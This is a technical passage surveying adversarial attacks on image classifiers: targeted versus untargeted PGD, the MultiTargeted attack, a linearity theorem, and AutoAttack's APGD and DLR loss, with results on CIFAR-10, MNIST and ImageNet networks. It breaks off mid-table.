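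In the three-class example, the search moves toward class 1 from the start and never drifts, so fixing the leading class as the target would only make the mistake permanent. On two adversarially trained networks, *Opportunistic Target Selection* found no significant benefit from targeting, even toward an "oracle" class. But the oracle class came from an ordinary untargeted run, and the paper didn't test any image against all the wrong classes, so the result doesn't show whether the attack could have reached another class when the untargeted run failed.

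### Why better classifiers make it worse

To measure how common stalls are beyond one hand-picked example, Gowal and colleagues generated a million linear classifiers with random weights and biases between −1 and 1. They set the clean input to zero and the budget to one, took the class with the highest logit at zero as the true class, and measured success only on inputs for which an error existed. With three classes, untargeted PGD with two restarts found the error 96.16% of the time, while one targeted run per wrong class always found it.

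All of the failures came from inputs on which only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. On those, untargeted PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time. When both were reachable, it never failed. (The two percentages imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable class.)

The score is perfect because a margin search that stops at a local maximum on a linear classifier has found the best possible point for the leading wrong class there, $j$. Near that point, the logit difference for $j$ can't exceed the margin, and the margin can't exceed its value at the point. So the point is also a local maximum of the logit difference for $j$. That difference is linear, and on a convex budget every local maximum of a linear function is global.

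If every wrong class is reachable, the model misclassifies the input at every such stopping point, so the margin search succeeds wherever it starts. The search can stall only if an unreachable class can still have the highest score among the wrong classes at its own best point, as class 1 does at $d = 1$.

Improving a classifier tends to reduce the number of wrong classes an attack can reach, which makes an untargeted search more likely to stall. Gowal and colleagues call a small number of reachable classes "the hallmark of good classifiers". If a classifier is poor, most wrong classes may be reachable, so the search will find an error whichever way it goes. With a good ten-class classifier, only one of the nine wrong classes may be reachable, and the search can hit a dead end by moving toward any of the other eight. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with more classes, allowing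 one restart per wrong class, and again found that untargeted PGD did worse as the number of reachable classes fell.

The error in measured robust accuracy can differ between defenses. Suppose two networks each have a true robust accuracy of 50%, but vulnerable images can be pushed into five wrong classes on the first network and only one on the second. An untargeted attack will probably fail on more of the second network's vulnerable images, making that network look more robust even though the two are equally robust by the usual definition.

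This experiment used random weights rather than a trained network, so its failure rates aren't estimates for real defenses. In particular, the 7.61% failure rate with two restarts is weak evidence of how often the search would fail on a network whose random starts all have nearly the same logits.

### The guarantee for linear classifiers

Gowal and colleagues generalized the example into a theorem. If the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the budget, and the budget is convex, then $C - 1$ targeted runs, one for each wrong class, find an optimal attack. A budget is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets do.

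To prove this, write the logit difference for class $i$ as a function of the perturbation:

$$\ell_i(\delta) = \ell_i(0) + g_i \cdot \delta, \qquad g_i = \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y.$$

Since the classifier is linear, $g_i$ is the same everywhere in the budget. *Convex Optimization* proves the fact needed next, that any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. *Convex Optimization* (2014) is a work on optimization algorithms, and its result applies to $-\ell_i$, because a linear function is convex whichever way up it is. Every local maximum of $\ell_i$ is therefore a global one, and a targeted run that converges reaches it from any start. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the maximum even has a formula. Each pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its entry in $g_i$, which gives

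$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_i(\delta) = \ell_i(0) + \epsilon \, \|g_i\|_1.$$

(Pixels already close to black or white move only as far as the valid range allows.) The last step is to compare the $C - 1$ maxima. The order of two maximizations doesn't matter, so the largest of these maxima is the largest margin anywhere in the budget. That margin is positive exactly when an error exists, which completes the proof.

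In the three-class example, the formula gives $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for class 1 and $-7.8 + 8 = 0.2$ for class 2. A classifier this simple can be evaluated without running an attack, but the theorem is also relevant to neural networks because they may be nearly linear within a small perturbation budget.

The proof fails for the margin loss at the step that uses convexity. The margin is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Convexity rules out misleading local minima, but an attacker maximizes the margin, and a convex function can still have misleading local maxima.

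The theorem assumes that each run converges, which is a mild condition under an $\ell_\infty$ budget with sign steps. The step sizes must add up to at least $2\epsilon$, because a pixel may have to cross the whole allowed range. The theorem shows only that targeted runs are at least as strong as the margin search, although Gowal and colleagues say "stronger" in one version of it. When every wrong class is reachable, both methods always succeed, so they are equally strong.

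They add that the guarantee extends to any model whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. This is right for an $\ell_\infty$ budget if each input always changes a given difference in the same direction, since the search then ends in the correct corner. The guarantee can fail under an $\ell_2$ budget. For example, a logit difference of $a^3 + 0.9b^3$ plus a constant increases with both inputs $a$ and $b$. Within a circle of radius 1, it has one peak at $a = 1$ and a slightly lower one at $b = 1$, where a search can stop.

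Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the theorem covers only linear functions, while their own result holds for any classifier. But their result is again the exchange of maxima, and it assumes the maximum for each class is already known. The linear theorem covers far fewer classifiers because it also guarantees that gradient ascent will reach those maxima.

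### A cross-entropy peak that no target selects

As Gowal and colleagues word the theorem, no allowed input has a higher surrogate loss than the one the targeted runs find, and they count both the margin and cross-entropy as surrogates. This is correct for the margin, but it is wrong for cross-entropy even if the classifier is linear.

Suppose the attacker controls two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the logit differences for two classes are $a - 0.1b$ and $b - 0.1a$. The targeted run for the first class ends at the corner $(1, -1)$ and the run for the second ends at $(-1, 1)$, each with a logit difference of 1.1 for its target. Cross-entropy is about 1.47 at both corners, but it peaks at about 1.78 at $(1, 1)$, where both differences are 0.9. Neither targeted run ends there. Cross-entropy is higher at that corner because two fairly large logit differences add more to the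 loss than one slightly larger one.

This does no harm yet, because the classifier is wrong at all three corners. But suppose both differences are 1 lower, so the classifier gets the clean image right by a clear margin.

| Corner $(a, b)$ | First class minus true | Second class minus true | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 | correct |
| (1, −1) | +0.1 | −2.1 | 0.80 | wrong |
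| (−1, 1) | −2.1 | +0.1 | 0.80 | wrong |

The point with the highest cross-entropy is now one that the classifier gets right. Restarts don't help, because the cross-entropy gradient is positive in both inputs throughout the square, so every run finishes at $(1, 1)$. An evaluator who checks the prediction after each step would do a little better, because with small sign steps about a quarter of the runs from random starts pass through an error on the way, though a run from the clean image doesn't. The margin search ends at one of the two errors wherever it starts, so the failure here is due to cross-entropy, not to untargeted search in general.

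Robey and colleagues give a similar example for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8, again with two inputs and three classes. The perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy leaves the true class ahead, with a logit of 0.2 against 0 for each of the others. A targeted search ends with the true class at 0.43 and the target class at 0.57. The example doesn't affect the part of the theorem that matters for measuring robustness, which is that targeted runs on a linear classifier find the largest margin, and hence an error if there is one.

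### When the allowed set is not convex

The theorem also depends on the shape of the allowed set. An $\ell_\infty$ budget is a box in pixel space, but the network's layers change its shape. Gowal and colleagues consider the set of values that the earlier layers can produce from the allowed images and pass to the last layer, which is usually linear. They say that if this set isn't convex, it is impossible to prove that targeted runs are more efficient.

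They illustrate this with an example that has two inputs, three classes and linear logits, but a non-convex allowed set. The largest margin is in the top right-hand corner, and the margin search reaches it from a larger region of starting points than the targeted runs. If the input is shifted slightly, the targeted runs reach the largest margin from the larger region.

A margin search, which follows the leading class, can sometimes beat trying each class in turn. For example, the search space might be two rooms side by side, joined by a corridor along the bottom, with an error in the top right-hand corner of the right-hand room. The logit difference for class 2 rises upward and to the right, and the one for class 1 rises only to the right. All the searches start near the bottom of the left-hand room, where class 1 leads. The search toward class 2 gets stuck in the top right-hand corner of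 the left-hand room. The search toward class 1 goes through the corridor to the far wall and stops below the error. The margin search follows class 1 through the corridor, switches to class 2 when class 2 takes the lead, and climbs to the error.

Even a convex set of values at the last layer wouldn't be enough for a guarantee, although Gowal and colleagues suggest it would. Suppose all the logits depend linearly on one number computed by the earlier layers, and this number rises, dips and then rises higher as an input changes. Its possible values form an interval, which is convex, but a targeted search that starts on the lower hill still stops there. The formal theorem by Gowal and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the whole classifier to be linear within the budget.

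How well the theorem describes a real network therefore depends on how close to linear the network is within the budget. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that the cross-entropy loss was convex along the straight line between two local maxima, as it would be for a linear classifier, though other functions can have this property too. Gowal and colleagues cited later, more direct evidence that adversarially trained networks tend to behave linearly near their training images, and they expected targeted runs to do well on such networks.

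## The MultiTargeted attack and its first results, 2019

Gowal and colleagues tested this expectation with their MultiTargeted attack, which is PGD with a new target class at each restart. Similar attacks already existed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited attacks on a robust MNIST network and ranked them by how far they lowered its accuracy. In May 2018 Samarth Gupta entered an attack on the logit difference "for optimally chosen target label", which lowered accuracy to 88.85%, further than any earlier white-box entry. In July 2019 *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, which shares three authors with the MultiTargeted paper, used a targeted search for every class. Gowal and colleagues added a comparison with untargeted PGD at equal computation and an explanation of when targets should help.

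### The algorithm

For each image, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Take the next wrong class $t$ from a list of targets and set the loss to $z_t - z_y$.
2. Reset the optimizer, so that nothing carries over from the previous target.
3. Draw a random starting point within the budget.
4. Take one PGD step on that loss.
5. Check the prediction. If it is wrong, whatever the class, keep the image and stop.
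6. Otherwise repeat steps 4 and 5 until the run has taken $K$ steps.
7. Go back to step 1. At the end of the list, start again from the top, until the restarts run out.

Ordinary PGD differs only in step 1, where it uses the same loss for every restart. With nine wrong classes and 180 restarts, MultiTargeted uses 20 restarts to target each class.

For ImageNet, the list can be cut to the top-k targets, the wrong classes with fewer than $k$ other wrong classes above them:

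$$\mathcal{T}_k = \left\{\, t \neq y \;:\; \left|\{\, i \neq y : z_i > z_t \,\}\right| < k \,\right\}.$$

Gowal and colleagues also built a combined attack that adds the margin loss to the end of MultiTargeted's list of losses, because a margin search can sometimes find an error that every targeted search misses. On a ten-class dataset, each round then has nine targeted runs and one untargeted run, which takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted alone.

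### Matching the computation

Both attacks got the same number of gradient steps per image:

$$K_{\text{PGD}} \times \text{restarts} \;=\; K_{\text{MT}} \times \text{restarts per target} \times \text{targets}.$$

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, PGD took 1,000 steps from each of 180 starting points. MultiTargeted took 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting points for each of nine targets. Both come to 180,000 steps. (An attack can stop at the first error, so only the images that resist it use the full amount.)

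Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD by grid search over optimizers, losses and step sizes, and reported the combination that found the most errors. They ran MultiTargeted with one setting throughout. It used Adam, which scales each pixel's step using a running record of past gradients, with a step size of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 at three-quarters. On CIFAR-10, where a pixel can move by only about 0.03 in either direction, the first step sends nearly every pixel to the edge of its range. The later, smaller steps make finer adjustments.

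This arrangement favors PGD, since the steps spent on the grid search don't count toward its 180,000 and the grid included MultiTargeted's own schedule. But the fixed setting was already the group's usual starting point for tuning PGD, after a year of testing attacks on many networks.

Tuning PGD made a large difference on one CIFAR-10 network. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained the network with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and keep a leaderboard of attacks on it. A single run of untuned PGD with 1,000 sign steps reduces the network's accuracy to 56.43%. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD and divided the same number of steps among 20 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 54.05%. This 2.4-point difference is almost four times MultiTargeted's gain over tuned PGD on the same network, so comparing MultiTargeted with untuned PGD could have greatly exaggerated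 the benefit of using targets.

### CIFAR-10

The table shows the accuracy of the TRADES network and a network from Mądry's group under each attack. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Before MultiTargeted, it had produced the lowest recorded accuracy on both networks.

| Attack | Steps per image | Mądry network | TRADES network |
|---|---|---|---|
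| FAB | | 44.51% | 53.44% |
| Tuned untargeted PGD | 180,000 | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted | 180,000 | 44.05% | 53.07% |
| Combined attack | 200,000 | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| Last three together | 560,000 | 44.03% | 53.05% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so MultiTargeted found errors on 46 more images than PGD for the Mądry network and on 63 more for the TRADES network. These gains are small for such a large amount of computation, but the combined attack missed almost none of the errors that PGD found. On the Mądry network, adding PGD's results to those of the combined attack didn't lower the accuracy, so the combined attack had already found every error PGD found. On the TRADES network, the combined attack missed two.

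All three attacks missed some errors. By December 2020, the leaderboard of Zhang and colleagues listed an attack that reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 52.92%, with errors on at least 13 more images.

Gowal and colleagues also varied the number of targets, using 200-step runs and 20 restarts per target. They attacked the TRADES network, another network from Mądry's group, a 106-layer network trained partly on unlabeled images, and one they trained themselves. With all nine targets, MultiTargeted was the strongest attack on each network. With only two targets, it clearly beat PGD on every network except Mądry's when both attacks used 8,000 steps per image.

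The accuracy measured with PGD hardly changed as the number of restarts increased. On Mądry's network, one restart per target found more errors than hundreds of untargeted restarts, and Gowal and colleagues say the other three networks behaved the same way. They take this as a sign that, for some images, an untargeted search finds the error from very few starting points.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* that random starts with similar logits also have similar gradients. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) was 0.90, and it was 0.94 at the points where the runs finished.

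Better starting points help PGD find some of the adversarial examples it otherwise misses. Tashiro and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on the Mądry network in the table, using starting points spread out in logit space. With 20 restarts, this reduced accuracy to 44.32%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD with 180 ordinary restarts and 44.05% for MultiTargeted.

Using targets in an attack can also change which defense looks best. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* compares training methods under an untargeted attack and a multi-targeted one, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The three networks below have the same architecture. Local linearity regularization, the paper's own method, penalizes a network when its loss is nonlinear within the budget.

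| Training method | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 |
| Local linearity regularization | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 |

The adversarially trained network ranks first of the three networks under the untargeted attack and last under the multi-targeted one. The paper labels these attacks "strong" and "very strong", so extra computation may account for part of the drop. Even so, an evaluator who ran only the untargeted attack would have recommended the weakest of the three.

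### The feature-denoising networks

On ImageNet, the attack changed the comparison between two networks released with *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018). One was a plain ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network. The other added four blocks meant to remove the noise that a perturbation causes inside the network. Each block smooths the network's internal feature maps by computing weighted averages over them, then adds the result back to the original maps.

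Both networks had been trained on attacks toward random targets, and Xie and colleagues tested them in a similar way, with one random target per image and a budget of 16/255. However, they counted any wrong answer as an error, as in an untargeted attack.

| Test | Plain | With denoising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3% | 65.3% | 3.0 |
| 10 attack steps | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 |
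| 2,000 attack steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |

The denoising network is three percentage points more accurate than the plain network on clean images, which could explain most of its lead under attack. After 2,000 steps, the plain network keeps 63% of its clean accuracy and the denoising network keeps 65%.

Gowal and colleagues attacked both networks, and a third they had trained themselves, at the same budget. MultiTargeted beat untargeted PGD on all three with as few as two targets. The denoising network did better than the plain one under PGD, but the two were level under MultiTargeted, even though the denoising network was 2.7 points more accurate on the first 1,000 clean test images. If the attacks used the same 1,000 images, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, so the two networks were only approximately level.

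This result is compatible with a real advantage against random targets. Suppose a plain network and a denoising network both classify the same 100 images correctly, and both are vulnerable on the same 60. On each vulnerable image, an attacker can reach 300 of the 999 wrong classes on the plain network but 200 on the denoising network. A perfect search toward one random target would then break about 18 images on the plain network and 12 on the denoising network, for accuracies of 82% and 88%. A perfect search toward every class would break all 60 vulnerable images on each network.

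Fewer reachable classes would also explain the gap under untargeted PGD, which stalls more often when it can't reach most wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest this, but they infer the smaller number of reachable classes from the random-target scores rather than counting them. Counting would require a separate search toward each of the 999 wrong classes for every image. Gowal and colleagues also attacked only the top-k classes, so the two networks could still differ in their errors toward other classes.

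### MNIST, where untargeted PGD did better

On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, tuned PGD did better than MultiTargeted. The budget there is 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and both attacks took 1.8 million steps per image. PGD left 88.21% of images correctly classified and MultiTargeted left 88.43%, a difference of 22 images. The combined attack left 88.36%, worse than PGD although it took 11% more steps. All three together left 88.18%, so PGD missed only three of the errors that the other two found.

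(The leaderboard lists 88.36% under the name "MultiTargeted". That is the combined attack's score, and the group's own tuned PGD would have ranked higher.)

Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with a tenth of the computation and two more MNIST networks. One was the same size as Mądry's, and the other was much smaller.

| MNIST network | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 per target | MultiTargeted, 180 per target |
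|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The attacks in the first two columns of results use the same amount of compute. PGD does better on both larger networks, by almost one point on one of them, and MultiTargeted does better on the smaller one. The last column shows that MultiTargeted can match PGD on the larger networks if it uses as many restarts per target as PGD uses in total, but it then takes nine times as many steps.

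Their explanation is that restarts matter more than the choice of loss on the larger MNIST networks. If the loss has many small peaks, each new starting point gives the search another chance to land near a high one. MultiTargeted divides its restarts among nine classes. In the largest test, when an image had only one reachable class, just 200 of MultiTargeted's runs targeted that class, while any of PGD's 1,800 runs could reach it.

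Other results support the first part of this explanation. On the leaderboard of Mądry and colleagues, one 100-step PGD run leaves 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lower this to 89.62%. Tashiro and colleagues tested six published CIFAR-10 defenses and found that going from one run to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points on five of them. In January 2020, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%. It beat the MultiTargeted entry, as one might expect if gradients are a poor guide on this network. The best entry, from August 2021, left 88.00%, so the three attacks of 2019 had together missed at least 18 errors.

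### How well linearity explains the results

The theorem about linear classifiers may explain the difference between datasets. If the CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear within the budget and the larger MNIST networks aren't, a targeted run should usually reach its maximum on CIFAR-10 but often fall short of it on MNIST.

To check this, Gowal and colleagues picked 100 random points within the budget around a test image, computed the gradient of a logit at each point, and stacked the gradients as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how much its rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. A linear logit has the same gradient everywhere, so its matrix would have identical rows and only one nonzero singular value. If the gradients point in many different directions, many singular values will be large. They divided the singular values by the largest one,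 sorted them from largest to smallest, and averaged the resulting curves over all the logits and ten test images. A steeper curve indicates a more nearly linear network.

The curves fell more steeply for the three CIFAR-10 networks than for the three MNIST networks. Among the MNIST networks, the curve fell most steeply for the small one, the only one on which MultiTargeted had performed best with equal compute. The explanation predicts this ordering, but the evidence comes from only six networks and ten images per dataset. The perturbation budget per pixel is also almost ten times as large for MNIST as for CIFAR-10, which gives even a gently curved function more room to bend. The small MNIST network is both more linear and less robust than the other two, with about 74% accuracy under attack compared with their 88% or more.

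The measure can also make a curved function look linear. Suppose a logit rises and falls in waves as the image changes along one direction and stays constant along all others. All its gradients lie along the same line, so the matrix has one nonzero singular value, yet a search can stop on any of the waves.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* uses a measure that would detect the waves. It looks for the point in the budget where a straight-line prediction from the clean image is most wrong:

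$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \right|.$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. For CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 after adversarial training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 after training with four or more. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The lower value supports the claim that well-trained robust networks are close to linear on CIFAR-10, but $\gamma$ describes the loss, which can be flat where the logits curve.

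Changing the starting points also tests the explanation, because on a linear network they should matter only to the untargeted attack. Tashiro and colleagues compared ordinary and spread-out starts for both kinds of attack, with 20 restarts each. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, spreading out the starts lowered accuracy under the untargeted attack from 46.03% to 44.32%. The success rate of attacks on a random target barely changed, from 23.67% to 23.87%. A nearly linear network would produce this pattern.

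The feature-denoising network was an exception. With a budget of 16/255, spreading out the starting points raised the targeted success rate from 30.9% to 36.5%. The network is therefore far from linear over that budget, unless the ordinary runs needed more steps. MultiTargeted still beat untargeted PGD on this network, so targets can help even where the theorem describes the network poorly.

Switching to a multi-targeted attack does not always reduce accuracy more for a more linear network. The network trained with local linearity regularization lost 2.1 points when the attack changed from untargeted to multi-targeted, while the one with ordinary adversarial training lost 5.5. The number of reachable classes may explain the difference.

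## AutoAttack makes nine targets the standard, 2020

MultiTargeted took 180,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, and results on the TRADES network had shown that tuning PGD could matter more than adding targets. Most evaluators had neither the compute to run such an attack nor the experience to tune one. In early 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 32 of the first 33 networks they tested, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the defense's developers had reported, by more than ten percentage points on 13 of them.

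That first version had no targeted searches. A revision in August 2020 added searches targeting nine classes, and two months later RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. It was still the standard in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein blamed many of the inflated scores on two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. To replace the fixed step size, they introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, and decides at a series of checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

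APGD adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point it has found. The search therefore explores the perturbation budget with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

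APGD gains little over fixed-step PGD on ordinary adversarially trained networks. With cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts, the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD left the Mądry network with 44.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and APGD left it with 44.56%. But no single fixed step was best on every network, and APGD did at least as well as all six on 36 of 49 networks. The exceptions include several defenses on which a constant step of $2\epsilon$ worked much better. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss so badly that huge jumps, a kind of informed random search, work better than following the slope.

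### When the gradient vanishes

In the three-class example, cross-entropy sent the search toward the wrong class. It can also leave the search with no direction. Its gradient weights each wrong class by that class's current probability, so if the network is almost certain of the true class, every weight is close to zero. Small weights do no harm by themselves, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but the attack stalls if the computer rounds them to exactly zero. Single-precision arithmetic has no positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so a class whose logit is a little over 100 below the true class's gets a probability of zero. A defense can create such a gap by multiplying all its logits by a constant. If the true class leads by 2, multiplying by 60 makes the lead 120, which stops PGD on cross-entropy without changing any prediction.

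Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, using cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the network looked very robust. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower accuracy under attack, although the classifier was the same.

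The effect of the vanishing gradient is also visible in their main results. APGD and six versions of fixed-step PGD all left this network with exactly 78.94% accuracy, compared with 81.30% on clean images. Seven attacks would rarely produce the same figure if their searches moved at all.

The margin loss uses the logits directly, so its gradient doesn't pass through the softmax, which makes it useful for checking why an attack failed. If the gradient has vanished, switching to the margin loss should fix the problem without any targets. If the gradient is sound but leads the attack to a point that isn't adversarial, the margin loss may fail too. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted APGD with three losses, each with 100 steps and five restarts.

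| Network | Clean images | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |

For the first network, the margin loss nearly halves the measured accuracy, so the high score under cross-entropy came from rounding. On Zhang and Xu's network, the margin loss lowers the measured accuracy by only five points, although other attacks reduce it below 40%, so large logits can't be the main reason for the high score. The search could have chosen the wrong class or been stopped by a rough loss surface, and the table doesn't show which. On the Mądry network, cross-entropy was the most effective of the three losses.

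Vanishing gradients still mislead evaluators. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, tested a small network with a budget of 255/255. That budget lets an attacker replace the image entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero. Every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss failed this test, and one left 16% accuracy. The test takes little compute, and a failure proves that the attack is at fault, though it doesn't show whether rounding is the cause.

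### The DLR loss and its denominator

The margin avoids the softmax, but it still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it as well. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another gap between logits. Write $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ for the logits in descending order. Then

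$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits because, on correctly classified images, the numerator is already minus the gap between the largest and second-largest. If the denominator were that same gap, the loss on these images would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

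The denominator also changes the direction of the search. For a correctly classified image, let $r$ be the gap between first and second place divided by the gap between first and third, a number between 0 and 1. Differentiating the ratio gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{1}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} \left[ \nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (1-r)\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_1} - r\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3} \right].$$

The fraction in front doesn't affect a sign step, but the weights inside the brackets do. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, $r$ is 0.75. The search raises the runner-up with a weight of 1, lowers the third class with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the true class with a weight of 0.25. At first, it mostly separates the runner-up from the third class. As the runner-up approaches the true class, $r$ falls to zero and the search becomes an ordinary margin search.

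The margin loss did better than DLR on two of the three networks in the table, including the one with vanishing gradients. The case for DLR is that it has no catastrophic failures. In the first round of tests, untargeted APGD with DLR was less than 11 points behind the best single attack on every network, while APGD with cross-entropy was once 85 points behind.

A targeted version replaces the leading wrong class in the numerator with a chosen class $t$:

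$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}.$$

The old denominator would no longer work for every target. If $t$ had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would again be stuck at −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this, but the loss then needs at least four classes, so APGD-T, the targeted APGD that uses it, can't run on a three-class problem.

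When the target starts far down the ranking, the new denominator makes the search begin by raising the true class's logit slightly as well as raising the target's, while lowering those of the third and fourth classes. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the next three classes have 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the target has 0. The loss is −5/4, or −1.25. Raising the true logit to 6 increases the loss to −6/5, or −1.2. The search stops raising the true logit once the target has passed the average of the third and fourth highest logits. On a correctly classified clean image, seven of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes start at or below that average.

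The plain logit difference does not have this quirk. Its guarantee for linear classifiers does not automatically apply to targeted DLR, because the classes in the denominator can change during the search.

### The August revision

The first version of AutoAttack ran APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and FAB, the minimum-distance attack that had set records on CIFAR-10 before MultiTargeted. All three were untargeted and used five restarts of 100 steps. The fourth attack was Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients. Targeted searches were available only in AutoAttack+, an optional package that needed more computation.

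In August 2020, the targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB joined the standard package. According to the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), this made the evaluation faster and more accurate and allowed it to scale to datasets with many classes. The untargeted versions, with their restarts, moved to AutoAttack+. APGD with cross-entropy stayed in the standard package, but without restarts.

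The targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 that is every wrong class, so APGD-T does much the same as MultiTargeted with one restart per target. Nine targets are 9% of the wrong classes on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 0.9% on ImageNet. Nine is a compromise to limit running time, according to Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), whose *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proposes a different way to rank the classes.

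FAB needed targets for another reason, to reduce computation. At each step it moves toward the class boundary that looks closest under a linear approximation, as DeepFool does, but also pulls the search back toward the clean image. Comparing all the boundaries requires the gradient of every logit, which takes about a thousand backward passes per step on ImageNet. The targeted version, FAB-T, considers only the boundary between the true class and one target, so it needs one backward pass per step. AutoAttack counts the result as an error if the perturbation fits within the budget.

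AutoAttack also has a version for networks with random components, which averages the gradient over 20 evaluations at each step. This version runs only untargeted APGD, with each of the two losses, so targeted attacks became standard only for deterministic networks.

### What the targets added

Three CIFAR-10 classifiers appear in both editions of the paper with separate figures for each attack, so readers can compare the untargeted and targeted forms directly. One is a convolutional network by Song and colleagues, attacked with a budget of 4/255. The other two are ensembles by Pang and colleagues, attacked with a budget of 0.02. Each ensemble consists of three small networks trained to differ from one another.

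| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, untargeted | APGD-T | FAB, untargeted | FAB-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 57.43% | 57.79% | 56.51% | 57.37% | 56.86% |
| Pang, first ensemble | 5.02% | 8.61% | 1.74% | 4.54% | 2.45% |
| Pang, second ensemble | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.06% |

Both attacks are stronger with targets on all three networks, and APGD-T is the strongest in each row. On the first ensemble, it leaves 174 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, while untargeted APGD-DLR leaves 861. On Song's network, APGD-T alone matches the full AutoAttack, so the other three attacks break no additional images. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted attacks, because their nine runs take 1.8 times as many steps as the five untargeted runs.

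Considering both APGD attacks together matches the computation better. Ten untargeted runs, five with each loss, use 2,000 passes per image, as do the one cross-entropy run and nine targeted runs that replaced them. The next table therefore compares the two versions of the whole ensemble. It also includes untargeted APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts for reference.

| Network | APGD-CE | First AutoAttack | Revised AutoAttack |
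|---|---|---|---|
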